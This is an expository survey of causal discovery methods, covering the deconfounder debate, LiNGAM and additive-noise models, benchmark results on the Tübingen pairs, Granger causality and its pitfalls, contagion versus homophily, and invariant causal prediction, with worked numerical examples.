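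Recording more variables helps if one of them is a confounder. It is less clear whether many other variables can make up for a confounder that nobody recorded. Wang and Blei argued in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) that they can when the data contain many possible causes of the same outcome. Their example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to revenue. Genre is a confounder, since action films hire certain actors and also tend to earn more. Even if nobody recorded genre, the cast lists provide some information about it, because actors from the same genre tend to appear together.

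The deconfounder method gives each film a hidden score, chosen so that among films with the same score, one actor's presence doesn't help predict another's. It then adjusts for this score as if the score were the missing confounder. The method is appealing because an analyst can check how well the scores explain the casts, even though no one can check that no confounder is missing. It still assumes that no hidden variable affects both revenue and the casting of just one actor, since such a variable would leave no pattern across casts.

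*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) showed that even when a hidden variable perfectly explains the pattern among the causes, their effects can remain unidentified. A numerical example about diet illustrates the argument. Let U be an unrecorded lifestyle variable that affects both body fat and how much people eat of each of 100 foods. All variables are normal with mean 0, and the noise terms are independent.

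- **Model 1:** U has variance 1. Each food is 0.1U plus noise of variance 1. Body fat is 0.025 times the sum of the foods, plus U, plus noise of variance 2.
- **Model 2:** U has variance 4. Each food is 0.05U plus noise of variance 1. Body fat is −0.025 times the sum of the foods, plus U, plus noise of variance 0.5.

In both models each food has variance 1.01, any two foods have covariance 0.01, each food has covariance 0.15 with body fat, and body fat has variance 3.625. The 101 recorded variables therefore have the same distribution, even though every food raises body fat in the first model and lowers it in the second. This happens because the data do not determine the scale of U. D'Amour proves that adding causes need not help. If each cause's effect shrinks as the number of causes grows, so that the variance of the outcome stays stable, the relative uncertainty about the effects never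 shrinks.

D'Amour proves that even when the causes uniquely determine the hidden variable's distribution, their effects are still unidentified unless there was no confounding or the analyst assumes a particular form for the outcome model. A different problem appears when there are so many causes that they reveal the hidden variable exactly. If a cast always reveals the genre, for example, no comedy has an action cast, so the producer can't compare the two kinds of cast within one genre. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) makes the same criticism and adds that restricting the outcome model may solve the problem but would make the method much less useful.

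Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, found a gap in the original proof. Their first counterexample is equivalent to a case in which doctors give exactly one of two useless drugs to patients who will recover anyway, and both or neither to patients who will not. Each drug is unrelated to prognosis, and the two drugs are unrelated to each other, so the deconfounder has nothing to correct. But all the patients on exactly one drug recover and no others do, so the combination of drugs appears to determine recovery.

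In a reply also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) stressed that their results require the data to determine the hidden score, which happens as the number of causes goes to infinity. Ogburn and colleagues accept that assumptions Wang and Blei added later do let the score control for confounding. However, the score is then a function of the causes, so some of the original theorems refer to combinations of score and causes that cannot occur. Ogburn and colleagues compare this to asking for an average among cases where A is 1 and A² is 10.

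The critics accept that such methods can work. In genetic studies, shared ancestry affects many genes and often the trait as well, and adjusting for patterns across the genome can remove much of the confounding. Ogburn and colleagues argue that this works because the patterns capture ancestry, not because adjusting for ancestry makes the genes independent.

Some extra variables are more useful than others. D'Amour recommends recording proxies, which carry information about the hidden confounder and have a known place in the causal graph. A few suitable proxies can identify an effect without any assumption about the shape of the outcome model. *Multiple Causes* (2019) argues that some of the causes can themselves serve as proxies when estimating the effects of others. Both approaches require knowing which variables the proxies affect, and the records alone do not show that.

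## Can the shape of the data show which variable is the cause?

Independence tests cannot tell X → Y from Y → X, because the two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class. But the joint distribution of two variables contains more information than whether they are independent. If an analyst assumes something about how causes act on effects, such as that they act linearly, the shape of the distribution sometimes fits only one direction.

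### Straight lines and non-normal noise

In the forward model from the running example, Y = 0.8X + 0.6V, X and V could be uniform instead of normal. With mean 0 and variance 1 as before, each would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.73 and 1.73, and the correlation between X and Y would still be 0.8. An analyst who doesn't know which variable is the cause can fit one straight line to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, then examine each line's residual, the part of the variable that the line fails to predict.

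When the analyst predicts Y from X, the best line has slope 0.8 and the residual is 0.6V. V is independent of X, so the residual has the same distribution at every value of X.

When the analyst predicts X from Y, the best slope is again 0.8, but the residual is X − 0.8Y, or 0.36X − 0.48V. This residual is uncorrelated with Y, as the residual of a best-fitting line always is, but it is not independent of Y. When Y is 0, the residual can be anything from −1.30 to 1.30. When Y is at its maximum of 2.42, X and V must both be at their maximums, so the residual must be −0.21. The residual is independent of the predictor only when the analyst predicts the effect from the cause.

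This trick fails if X and V are normal. On a plot of X against V, two uniform variables fill a square, while two normal ones form a round cloud. Y and the residual from the reverse regression are the coordinates of the same points along a tilted pair of perpendicular axes. Tilting the axes makes no difference to a round cloud, so Y and the residual are independent, just as X and V are. With a square, the tilt makes them dependent, because the corners limit which pairs of values can occur. The general result is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is normal. A single non-normal variable is therefore enough to show which variable is the cause, although it takes a lot of data to distinguish nearly normal noise from normal noise.

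Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, extended the idea to any number of variables. Their model, LiNGAM, assumes straight-line effects, no loops, and independent noise terms with non-normal distributions. Independent noise rules out hidden common causes. Unlike PC, LiNGAM doesn't need faithfulness. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Recover the noise terms with independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals that works only if the signals are non-normal. In the running example this gives two equations, "first noise = X" and "second noise = Y − 0.8X", in no particular order and up to an unknown scale.
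2. Match each noise term to its variable. The first equation doesn't contain Y, so its noise must belong to X, which leaves the second for Y. If the graph has no loops, exactly one matching works.
3. Rescale each equation so that the matched variable has a coefficient of 1. The other coefficients, with their signs flipped, are the strengths of the arrows.
4. Put the variables in an order in which no later one affects an earlier one.

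Independent component analysis sometimes gets stuck on a wrong answer. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) avoids this problem by using regressions like the ones above. The algorithm looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals when used to predict each of the others. That variable has no causes among the recorded variables. The algorithm then subtracts its effects from the others and repeats the search on what is left.

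If X and Y had a hidden common cause and no effect on each other, and all the noise were uniform, regressing either variable on the other would leave a residual that depends on the predictor. An analyst could tell from this that something was wrong with the model, but a curved relationship could produce the same pattern. Shimizu and colleagues point out that observational data can refute LiNGAM's assumptions but never fully confirm them.

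### Curved relationships

A curved relationship can show which variable is the cause even when all the noise is normal. Suppose X is normal with mean 0 and Y is X² plus a little independent noise. When an analyst predicts Y from X, the residual is just the noise, which doesn't depend on X. When the analyst predicts X from Y, positive and negative values of X are equally likely, so the best prediction is always 0 and the residual is X itself. This residual depends on Y, since it is close to −2 or 2 when Y is 4 and close to 0 when Y is 0.

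This is an additive-noise model, in which the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. Mooij and colleagues credit Patrik Hoyer and coauthors with proving in 2009 that such a model almost never fits in both directions. The exceptions are special combinations of curve and distribution, and the best known is a straight line with normal variables. Hoyer's method fits a flexible curve in each direction, measures how strongly the residual depends on the predictor, and picks the direction with the weaker dependence. Mooij and colleagues proved that, given enough data, a version of this method finds the causal direction if an additive-noise model fits only in that direction.

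Additive noise is a substantial assumption, because without it a reverse model always exists. For continuous data, the noise can be defined as the percentile of X among cases with the same Y. These percentiles are evenly spread at every value of Y, so the noise is independent of Y, and together with Y it determines X. Data from the parabola could therefore have come from Y causing X, with the noise determining whether X is near −2 or near 2. Since both models give the data the same probability, the analyst's preference for the additive one comes entirely from the prior odds.

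### Equal noise variances

Data with linear relationships and normal noise can also show which variable is the cause if the noise terms all have the same variance. Peters and Bühlmann (2012) proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* that the distribution then determines the whole graph, as long as every relevant variable is measured. With two variables, the effect must vary more than the cause because it has noise of the same variance plus variation from the cause. If X has variance 1 and Y = 0.5X plus noise of variance 1, then Y has variance 1.25.

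This assumption is weak because variance depends on units. If X is a length in meters, converting it to centimeters makes its variance grow 10,000-fold, and the method picks the wrong direction. The method can also fail when both variables share the same units. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) gives the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are distances, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

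### Why the true direction should be simpler

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, offer a general reason to expect asymmetries like these. A joint distribution can be split into the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect. For altitude and temperature, the first depends on where people built weather stations and the second on the physics of air. Knowing one doesn't help to describe the other, so the shortest description of the whole should simply be the two descriptions put together:

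K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X))

Here K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the distribution, and the equation holds up to a constant. The equation follows from the algorithmic Markov condition, which defines independence by description length instead of statistics. Under this condition, once we know an object's direct causes, knowing about things it doesn't affect can't help us describe it more briefly.

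To see how this can indicate which variable is the cause, suppose a filling machine has two settings, each used half the time. Packets average about 10 grams on the low setting and 14 on the high one, with a standard deviation of 1 gram on each. If the setting determines the weight, we can describe the data with a coin flip, two averages and a spread. If the weight determines the setting, we have to start with the distribution of weights, which has two humps and already takes both averages and the spread to describe. We then need a rule that switches the setting from low to high around exactly 12 grams, midway between the humps, with a sharpness that matches their width (a 13-gram packet would get the high setting 98% of the time). The same numbers appear in both parts of this second description, which would be a strange coincidence if the parts had separate origins.

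When both directions need such a coincidence, Janzing and Schölkopf reject both and suspect a hidden common cause, selection or a loop. They also prove that the description in the wrong direction is at most about twice as long as the one in the right direction. Sometimes it is not longer. In the running example with normal variables, the two descriptions have the same form with the variables swapped, so simplicity cannot show which variable is the cause.

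The principle is false wherever something has fitted the mechanism to the distribution of the cause. For example, a teacher might see that exam marks form two clusters and put the pass mark in the gap. The marks determine who passes, but the pass mark now contains information about their distribution, so the principle would suggest that passing caused the marks. Engineers often tune machines to their expected inputs, and evolution tunes sense organs to their surroundings, so the principle is least reliable in much the same systems as faithfulness. It is also hard to apply, because no program can compute K in general. Practical methods use a substitute, such as the fit of a simple curve, and different substitutes can give conflicting results.

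### How simulations leaked the answer

Researchers often test these methods on simulated data, where they know the true graph. Reisach and colleagues found that a common way of simulating data reveals the order of the variables. The simulations draw the strength of each arrow at random, typically between 0.5 and 2 in size, and add fresh noise at every variable, so variance tends to increase along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of directed paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. A share of 0.5 would make variance no better than guessing, and the simulated graphs averaged above 0.94.

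"Beware of the Simulated DAG" tests a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables from lowest to highest variance and regresses each one on those before it. On simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms of the time. When every variable was rescaled to variance 1, both algorithms failed to recover even the right Markov equivalence class. In real measurements of proteins in cells, variance increased from cause to effect along only 57% of causal paths, so success on the simulations is weak evidence of how the algorithms would do in biology.

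Some clues remain after rescaling. In a chain of four variables where each arrow has strength 1 and each noise term has variance 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. After rescaling, the correlations between neighbors are still 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, rising in the direction of the arrows. A method could use that pattern to orient chains in simulations without having learned anything about real causes. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) at least removes the simplest clue, the difference in variance, by rescaling both variables by default.

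### Accuracy on real pairs

Real data provide a better test but are scarce. Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, for which outside knowledge establishes which one is the cause. The collection, known as the Tübingen pairs, has since grown to 108. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes it as the only real-world set that the field widely accepts.

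Hoyer's method got 63% of the original pairs right, give or take 10 percentage points, where guessing would get 50%. The uncertainty is large because many of the 100 pairs come from the same source, so together they carry about as much information as 37 independent pairs. Mooij and colleagues had also compared 37 methods, some of which would do well by luck. Allowing for this, they estimated that they would need about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65% to be statistically significant.

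More recent figures are somewhat higher. In 2025, *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* reported 66.3% and 54.1% for two versions of its test on 98 pairs. Two papers from June 2026 each reran several methods on about 100 pairs. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) introduced a neural network trained only on simulated data. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) introduced a method based on ordinary file compression. It sorts each variable by the other, compresses the differences between successive values, and compares the file size with that for the same variable compressed unsorted. The variable whose file shrinks more is labeled the effect. The weighted figures below give related pairs less weight.

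| Method | Tested by | All pairs equal | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE (shortest description of a fitted curve) | Stienstra | 73% | 77.2% |
| File compression | Stienstra | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| SLOPPY (specialized for pairs) | Blöbaum and colleagues | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| FoundCause (neural network) | Blöbaum and colleagues | 76.5% | 68.4% |
| DirectLiNGAM | Blöbaum and colleagues | 49.0% | 49.8% |

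The best methods now get roughly 70% to 77% of the weighted pairs right. Their ranking depends on how the pairs are weighted, and the differences near the top are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for file compression, for example, runs from 63% to 85%, so it's unclear how much of the improvement since 2014 is real. DirectLiNGAM does no better than guessing, probably because few of these relationships are straight lines.

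Higher accuracy figures in the literature may leave out some pairs, and such figures aren't comparable with those for all pairs. SLOPE's published accuracy was 82.4%, but Stienstra could get close to that only by excluding the pairs on which SLOPE gave no answer. Giving no answer can be sensible when a method's score is indecisive, since file compression was right on 88% of the half of the pairs where its score was most decisive.

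A good score also doesn't show that a method works for the reason its theory gives. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that the causes in the Tübingen set are more often discrete than the effects, so a method could gain accuracy by detecting rounding. Stienstra tested file compression on reversible relationships without noise, where the theory predicted 50% accuracy. Compression scored 28%, and the result varied greatly with the shape of the curve, which suggests that the score partly reflects how the method rounds the data. SLOPE, the most accurate method on real pairs, scored below 50% on three sets of simulated pairs.

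The benchmark is also easier than the problem most researchers face, because one variable in each pair is guaranteed to cause the other. As Mooij and colleagues point out, epidemiologists and economists often know which way an effect would run and need to know whether a confounder explains the correlation instead. Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15% of the variables in 14 benchmark datasets and tested whether three methods, including FCI and their own, could identify which of the remaining pairs shared a hidden common cause. None scored above 0.09 on a scale where 1 means finding every such pair with no false alarms.

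## Does knowing what came first show what caused what?

A cause cannot come after its effect, so knowing when things happened rules out some causal graphs that independence tests cannot. Suppose each variable occurs at a different time, no common causes are hidden, and faithfulness holds. The independences then show which pairs of variables are directly linked, and the time order shows the direction of each link. This leaves only one graph in the Markov equivalence class.

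If there may be hidden common causes, time order rules out only some explanations. Suppose an observer records X on Monday and Y on Tuesday, and finds the correlation of 0.8 from the running example. Y can't have affected X, so the reverse model is impossible. But the forward model, in which X affects Y, and the common-cause model, in which X doesn't affect Y, still fit equally well. Time order also can't show which way an effect runs between variables from the same period, such as inflation and unemployment in the same month.

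### Granger causality

Many time series (repeated records of the same variable) change slowly, so two of them can correlate at many different delays. Finding that X tends to move before Y is therefore weak evidence that X affects Y. The economist Clive Granger proposed a stricter test. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, asked whether the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond all other available information:

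σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X)

Here U is all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and U − X is the same information without the history of X. Each σ² is the variance of the error in the best possible prediction of the current Y. If the inequality holds, X "Granger-causes" Y.

Granger admitted that U was completely unrealistic, and replaced it with whatever series the analyst has recorded. With two series and straight-line relationships, the test uses the equation

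Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + b₁X(t−1) + b₂X(t−2) + … + noise

and X Granger-causes Y if any of the b coefficients differs from zero. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, extended the definition to discrete data by using conditional independence. In this version, X does not Granger-cause Y if Y is independent of the past of X given the past of Y.

*Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (1980) tested for Granger causality between total advertising and consumer spending, judging models by how well they forecast data outside the sample used to fit them. It found no convincing evidence that advertising Granger-causes spending, but some evidence that spending Granger-causes advertising. That would make sense if firms set advertising budgets according to sales.

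The main weakness of the test is that a hidden common cause may reach one series before the other. Suppose an unrecorded variable Z drives X after one day and Y after two:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise

The daily values of Z and both noise terms are independent and each have variance 1, so X and Y each have variance 2. Yesterday's X and today's Y contain the same value of Z, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/2.

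| Past values used to predict today's Y | Variance of the prediction error |
|---|---|
| Y | 2 |
| Y and X | 1.5 |
| Y and Z | 1 |
| Y, X and Z | 1 |

Adding the past of X to the prediction of Y cuts the error variance by a quarter, so X Granger-causes Y. The past of Y doesn't help predict X, so the influence seems to run only from X to Y. But X does not appear in the rule for Y, and setting X to any value would leave Y unchanged. An analyst who had recorded Z could discover this, because X doesn't improve a prediction that already includes Z.

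Granger's paper has a similar example, and he concluded that adding the missing series would solve the problem. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, gives an everyday version in which a central bank's decision moves interest rates within a day but share prices take a week to respond fully. Interest rates will then help to predict share prices even if they don't affect them.

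Knowing the delays can sometimes rule out this explanation. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a hidden common cause can make X Granger-cause Y without making Y Granger-cause X only if the hidden cause reaches X before Y. The paper suggests discarding pairs in which each series Granger-causes the other, which removes some false positives but also some real effects. This doesn't help in the example with Z, where only one series falsely appears to influence the other.

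### When people act on what they expect

Expectations can make the order of events misleading. Columbia University's *Why social sciences are different (1)* gives the example of Christmas card sales, which generally come before Christmas but do not cause it. With monthly data, an analyst who looked back only one or two months would find that card sales Granger-cause Christmas. Looking back a full year would avoid this mistake, because last year's Christmas already predicts this year's perfectly.

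Irregular events are harder to deal with. Suppose a company decides in March to raise its June dividend, and investors who hear of the plan immediately bid up the shares. The share price then predicts the increase, which past dividends may not. An analyst would find that the price Granger-causes the dividend, even though the expected dividend raised the price. The company's plan is Z here, because it affects the price in March and the dividend in June. Pushing up the share price by buying heavily would not raise the dividend.

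### Records that are too slow

Time order is also less informative when the records are slower than the process. Brain scanners that use functional MRI typically record activity about every two seconds, as Solovyeva, Danks and colleagues (2023) note, while groups of neurons influence each other much faster. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, give an example in which slow recording hides a strong effect in each direction:

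X(t) = 0.6X(t−1) + 0.6Y(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.6X(t−1) − 0.6Y(t−1) + noise

Over two steps, Y affects X by two routes. Y affects X in the first step, and X carries that change forward (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Y also carries its own change forward with the sign reversed, and this affects X in the second step (−0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36). The two routes cancel, and so do the two routes from X to Y. If the noise is normally distributed, an analyst who records only every second step will see two independent series.

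Slow recording can also reverse arrows without the exact cancellation that example requires. *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series* (Danks and Plis, 2013) gives a rule for data recorded every u steps: an arrow from one variable to another appears whenever the true graph has a route of exactly u arrows from the first to the second. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and C affects A, each one step later, and none of them affects its own next value. (Loops are possible here because each arrow leads to a later time.) In data recorded every second step, the rule gives A → C, C → B and B → A, which reverses every arrow in the loop.

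These arrows correctly describe effects after two steps, but they are misleading about how to intervene. Holding B fixed would stop A from affecting C, because A affects C only through B. In the slow data, A seems to affect C directly, so holding B fixed would seem to make no difference.

Knowing the recording interval doesn't generally solve the problem. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016) explain in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* that even then, several candidates for the true graph may fit unlimited data. Their program searches for all of them, and could list up to 1,000 candidates within an hour for sparse graphs of 65 variables. Non-normal noise can help, as it does in LiNGAM. Gong and colleagues prove that it often makes the original effects identifiable if the analyst knows the interval and there are no hidden common causes.

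Averaging over time causes a related problem. Suppose X affects Y one day later, but an agency publishes only monthly averages. In a 30-day month, 29 of the daily effects fall within the same month and one falls in the next. Nearly the whole effect therefore looks simultaneous, and time order reveals little about its direction. Gong, Zhang and colleagues show in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series* that as the averaging period grows, a model with delayed effects turns into one with same-period effects. LiNGAM could then find the direction if the noise were non-normal and the arrows between different variables formed no loops. But averages of many independent terms are close to normal, so the direction becomes harder to find as the period gets longer.

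Averaging over things other than time can also make causal relations harder to recover. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies measurements that combine many cells. Averaging lowered an additive-noise method's score from 0.958 to 0.450 in simulations with curved relationships, but only from 1.000 to 0.830 in those with straight-line relationships.

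### Choosing what to hold fixed

Recording more series makes a hidden common cause less likely, but it can also make real effects harder to detect. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 468 months of temperatures in the tropical Pacific and British Columbia. Climate scientists know from physics that Pacific temperatures affect those in British Columbia and not the reverse. Yet simple correlations appeared in both directions, because Pacific temperatures persist from month to month. When Runge and colleagues held the past six months of both series fixed, the false link disappeared. The true link remained, at a delay of two months, with a partial correlation of about 0.10.

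They then added an artificial series that responded to the Pacific but had no effect on British Columbia. The same test detected the true link in only 53% of simulated versions, and in 40% after they added six more irrelevant series. Each extra series gives the test more coefficients to estimate, and the first also carries some of the same information as the real cause.

Runge and colleagues' method, PCMCI, holds fixed only the past values that seem to matter. It adapts the PC algorithm in two stages:

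1. **Find candidate causes.** For each variable, start with the past values of every series, up to some maximum delay. Delete those that are unrelated to the variable's current value. Then delete those that become independent of it given the strongest remaining candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on.
2. **Test each link.** To test whether X affects Y two months later, hold fixed the other candidate causes of Y and the candidate causes of the earlier X. The first group accounts for indirect effects and recorded common causes. The second prevents persistence within each series from producing too many false links.

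PCMCI detected the Pacific link more than 80% of the time even with all seven irrelevant series included. Runge and colleagues also simulated networks with 150 time points, where holding the entire past fixed detected about 80% of true links among five series and 40% among 20, and was impossible with many more series. PCMCI still had high detection rates when there were more past values than time points.

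PCMCI still assumes that the analyst has recorded every common cause. In the example with Z, it would report an arrow from X to Y. Runge and colleagues therefore treat the links it finds as hypotheses to test with more variables or with simulations. They consider the absence of a link more reliable, but that conclusion depends on faithfulness and on a test that can detect the relationship.

*Causality for Earth Science* (2024) reviews two extensions: PCMCI+, which also looks for same-period effects, and LPCMCI, which is for data with hidden common causes. *Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data* (2025) applied PCMCI+ to psychological symptoms, assuming that there were no hidden confounders and that the causal mechanisms stayed the same over time. Both assumptions are doubtful for symptoms. For example, a bad night's sleep might affect concentration in the morning and mood in the evening,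 making poor concentration look like a cause of low mood.

### Convergent cross mapping

Granger's definition works poorly for systems with little randomness. It requires what Encyclopedia.pub calls separability, meaning that removing a causal variable also removes the information about it. In a nearly deterministic system, the past of Y may already contain all the useful information about X. Dropping X then doesn't worsen the prediction of Y, even if X drives Y.

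George Sugihara and coauthors proposed convergent cross mapping in 2012 for systems such as populations of interacting species. If X drives Y, the history of Y should contain traces of X, so the method estimates the cause from the effect. To estimate X on a given day, it takes the last few values of Y up to that day, finds the most similar sequences elsewhere in the record, and averages the values of X that went with them. If the estimates become more accurate as the record grows and then level off, the analyst counts this as evidence that X affects Y.

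Critics of convergent cross mapping object that other situations can produce the same pattern. If X drives Y so strongly that the two become synchronized, each can be used to reconstruct the other, so the influence appears to run both ways. Two species that follow the seasons may also allow accurate reconstructions of each other even if they don't interact. The method therefore addresses one weakness of Granger's test, but it can still indicate a causal link between two variables that only share a driver.

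### Does obesity spread between friends?

In 2007 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that obesity seemed to spread through social networks. They found that a person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend became obese during the same interval. *Common sense*, an article on folk wisdom in medical research, recounts that their data came from the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts and covered more than 12,000 people over 32 years. They later reported similar patterns for smoking, happiness, loneliness, divorce and taste in music.

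*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two confounders that are almost always present in observational studies of contagion. One is a shared environment, as when a fast-food restaurant opens near two friends. The other is homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. In the paper's example, Pat and Lee become friends because both were recently injured, and the injuries also make both gain weight.

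Homophily can look like influence. Suppose half of a population has a hidden tendency to gain weight. In any year, 20% of people with the tendency gain a lot of weight, compared with 2% of everyone else. In 80% of friendships, both people have the tendency or both lack it, and nobody influences anybody. People whose friend gained a lot of weight last year then have a 15.4% chance of doing so this year, compared with 10.5% for people whose friend did not. The friend's weight gain came first only because the shared tendency happened to take effect earlier in the friend.

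In 2008 Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied standard methods from the contagion literature to acne, headaches and height, which friends were unlikely to pass on to each other. All three appeared to spread between friends, but the estimated effects shrank and lost statistical significance when they adjusted for shared surroundings. *A Review of Advancement on Influencing Factors of Acne* lists the acne result among social influences on the condition, although Cohen-Cole and Fletcher meant it as a warning about the methods.

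*Sex, Sport, IGF-1 and the Community Effect in Height Hypothesis* cites studies of obesity at a French high school and diabetes in Iran as evidence that the patterns attributed to contagion are not unique to Framingham. These studies do not rule out homophily, because similar people presumably become friends in France and Iran too.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that the problem is one of identification. Take two friends, Ian and Joey, whose hidden traits affect both their weight and whom they befriend. The causal graph contains this path:

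Joey's earlier weight ← Joey's trait → friendship ← Ian's trait → Ian's later weight

Friendship is a collider on this path. A study that compares friends holds friendship fixed, which opens the path and makes Joey's earlier weight predict Ian's later weight even if neither affects the other. Adjusting for Ian's earlier weight or following the friends for longer does not block the path. Even assuming linear effects with independent noise is not enough to identify Joey's influence on Ian.

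Christakis and Fowler used one-sided friendships to argue that friends influence each other. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, whereas a shared cause such as a new restaurant should affect both equally. They found such an asymmetry. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people tended to befriend others with a similar hidden trait but never influenced one another, and an asymmetry still appeared. This can happen if people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them and the trait's relationship to the outcome varies across its range.

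The proof leaves open the possibility that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas explain that researchers can identify influence if they record either the traits that affect the outcome or those that affect friendship. A 2009 study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging service came closer to this than most, matching people on 46 characteristics. But any unrecorded trait that affected both people's friendships and their interest in the online service could still have made influence look stronger than it was.

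## Can changing conditions take the place of experiments?

The forward and reverse models of X and Y fit the same data equally well, but only while conditions stay the same. Suppose the forward model is true, so Y = 0.8X + 0.6V, and in a later period the variance of X rises from 1 to 4. The rule for Y does not change, so predicting Y from X gives the same slope (0.8) and the same error variance (0.36) in both periods. But the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.8 to 1.10, and the error variance rises from 0.36 to 0.49.

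The reverse model can fit both periods only if the distribution of Y and the rule for X changed together in a way that happened to leave the prediction of Y from X unchanged. The forward model requires only one change. Many methods therefore assume that mechanism shifts are sparse, meaning that a change in conditions usually alters only a few mechanisms.

Each period here is an environment, a setting in which the mechanism of interest stays the same while some other mechanisms differ between settings. Countries, hospitals or blocks of years may also qualify. As Bühlmann (2018) recounts in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, the economist Trygve Haavelmo recognized in 1943 that a variable's relationship to its causes stays the same across such settings. Statisticians have only recently worked in the opposite direction, using stable relationships to find causes.

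### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding the direct causes of one chosen variable, Y. It has two steps:

1. Take every possible set of the other variables, including the empty set, and test whether it predicts Y in the same way in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
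2. Report only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, work through a chain of three variables. With the labels changed to X1 → Y → X2, the rules are:

X1 = σ × noise

Y = X1 + noise

X2 = 2Y + σ × noise

All noise terms have variance 1. For example, let X1 be rainfall, Y the flow of a river and X2 the reading on a gauge in the water. In the first environment σ is 1. In the second it is 2, so rainfall varies more and the gauge is less accurate.

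| Predictors of Y | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Error variance, first | Error variance, second | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.83 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |

Only the set containing X1 alone passes, so the method reports rainfall as the cause. Including the gauge would make predictions more accurate in both environments, but tampering with the gauge would not affect the river.

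Several sets often pass. If rainfall had changed but the gauge's accuracy had not, rainfall and the gauge together would also have predicted the flow in the same way in both environments. The second step resolves this by keeping only rainfall, the one variable that both passing sets share. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, the direct causes are the unique smallest invariant set. In its simulations with eight candidate variables and 1,000 records, larger sets that contained the direct causes also passed, as the theory predicts.

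Peters and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, every variable the method reports is a direct cause of Y. The set of true direct causes is one of the sets tested, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. The method reports only variables that belong to every passing set, so whenever the true set passes, every reported variable is a direct cause. The 5% limit holds without correction for multiple testing, even with 20 candidates and more than a million sets to test. The analyst doesn't need to assume faithfulness or know which variables the environments changed.

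However, the method often reports no causes. If only the gauge had changed, the flow would have had the same distribution in both environments, and the empty set would have passed. Because the empty set contains no variables, the method would not have reported rainfall. The same happens when there is only one environment, or when the environments don't differ in any way that affects Y.

More varied environments help the method find direct causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, when effects are linear and noise is normally distributed, the method finds every direct cause of Y, given enough data, if each variable other than Y has an environment in which an intervention targets it alone. In some graphs, intervening on one well-placed cause is enough.

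They also compared invariant causal prediction with other methods in 100 simulated settings. Its rate of false reports stayed at about 5%, while every other method had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. But it was less reliable at finding the complete set of causes. LiNGAM was the most reliable at this in 54 of the settings, and invariant causal prediction in 23.

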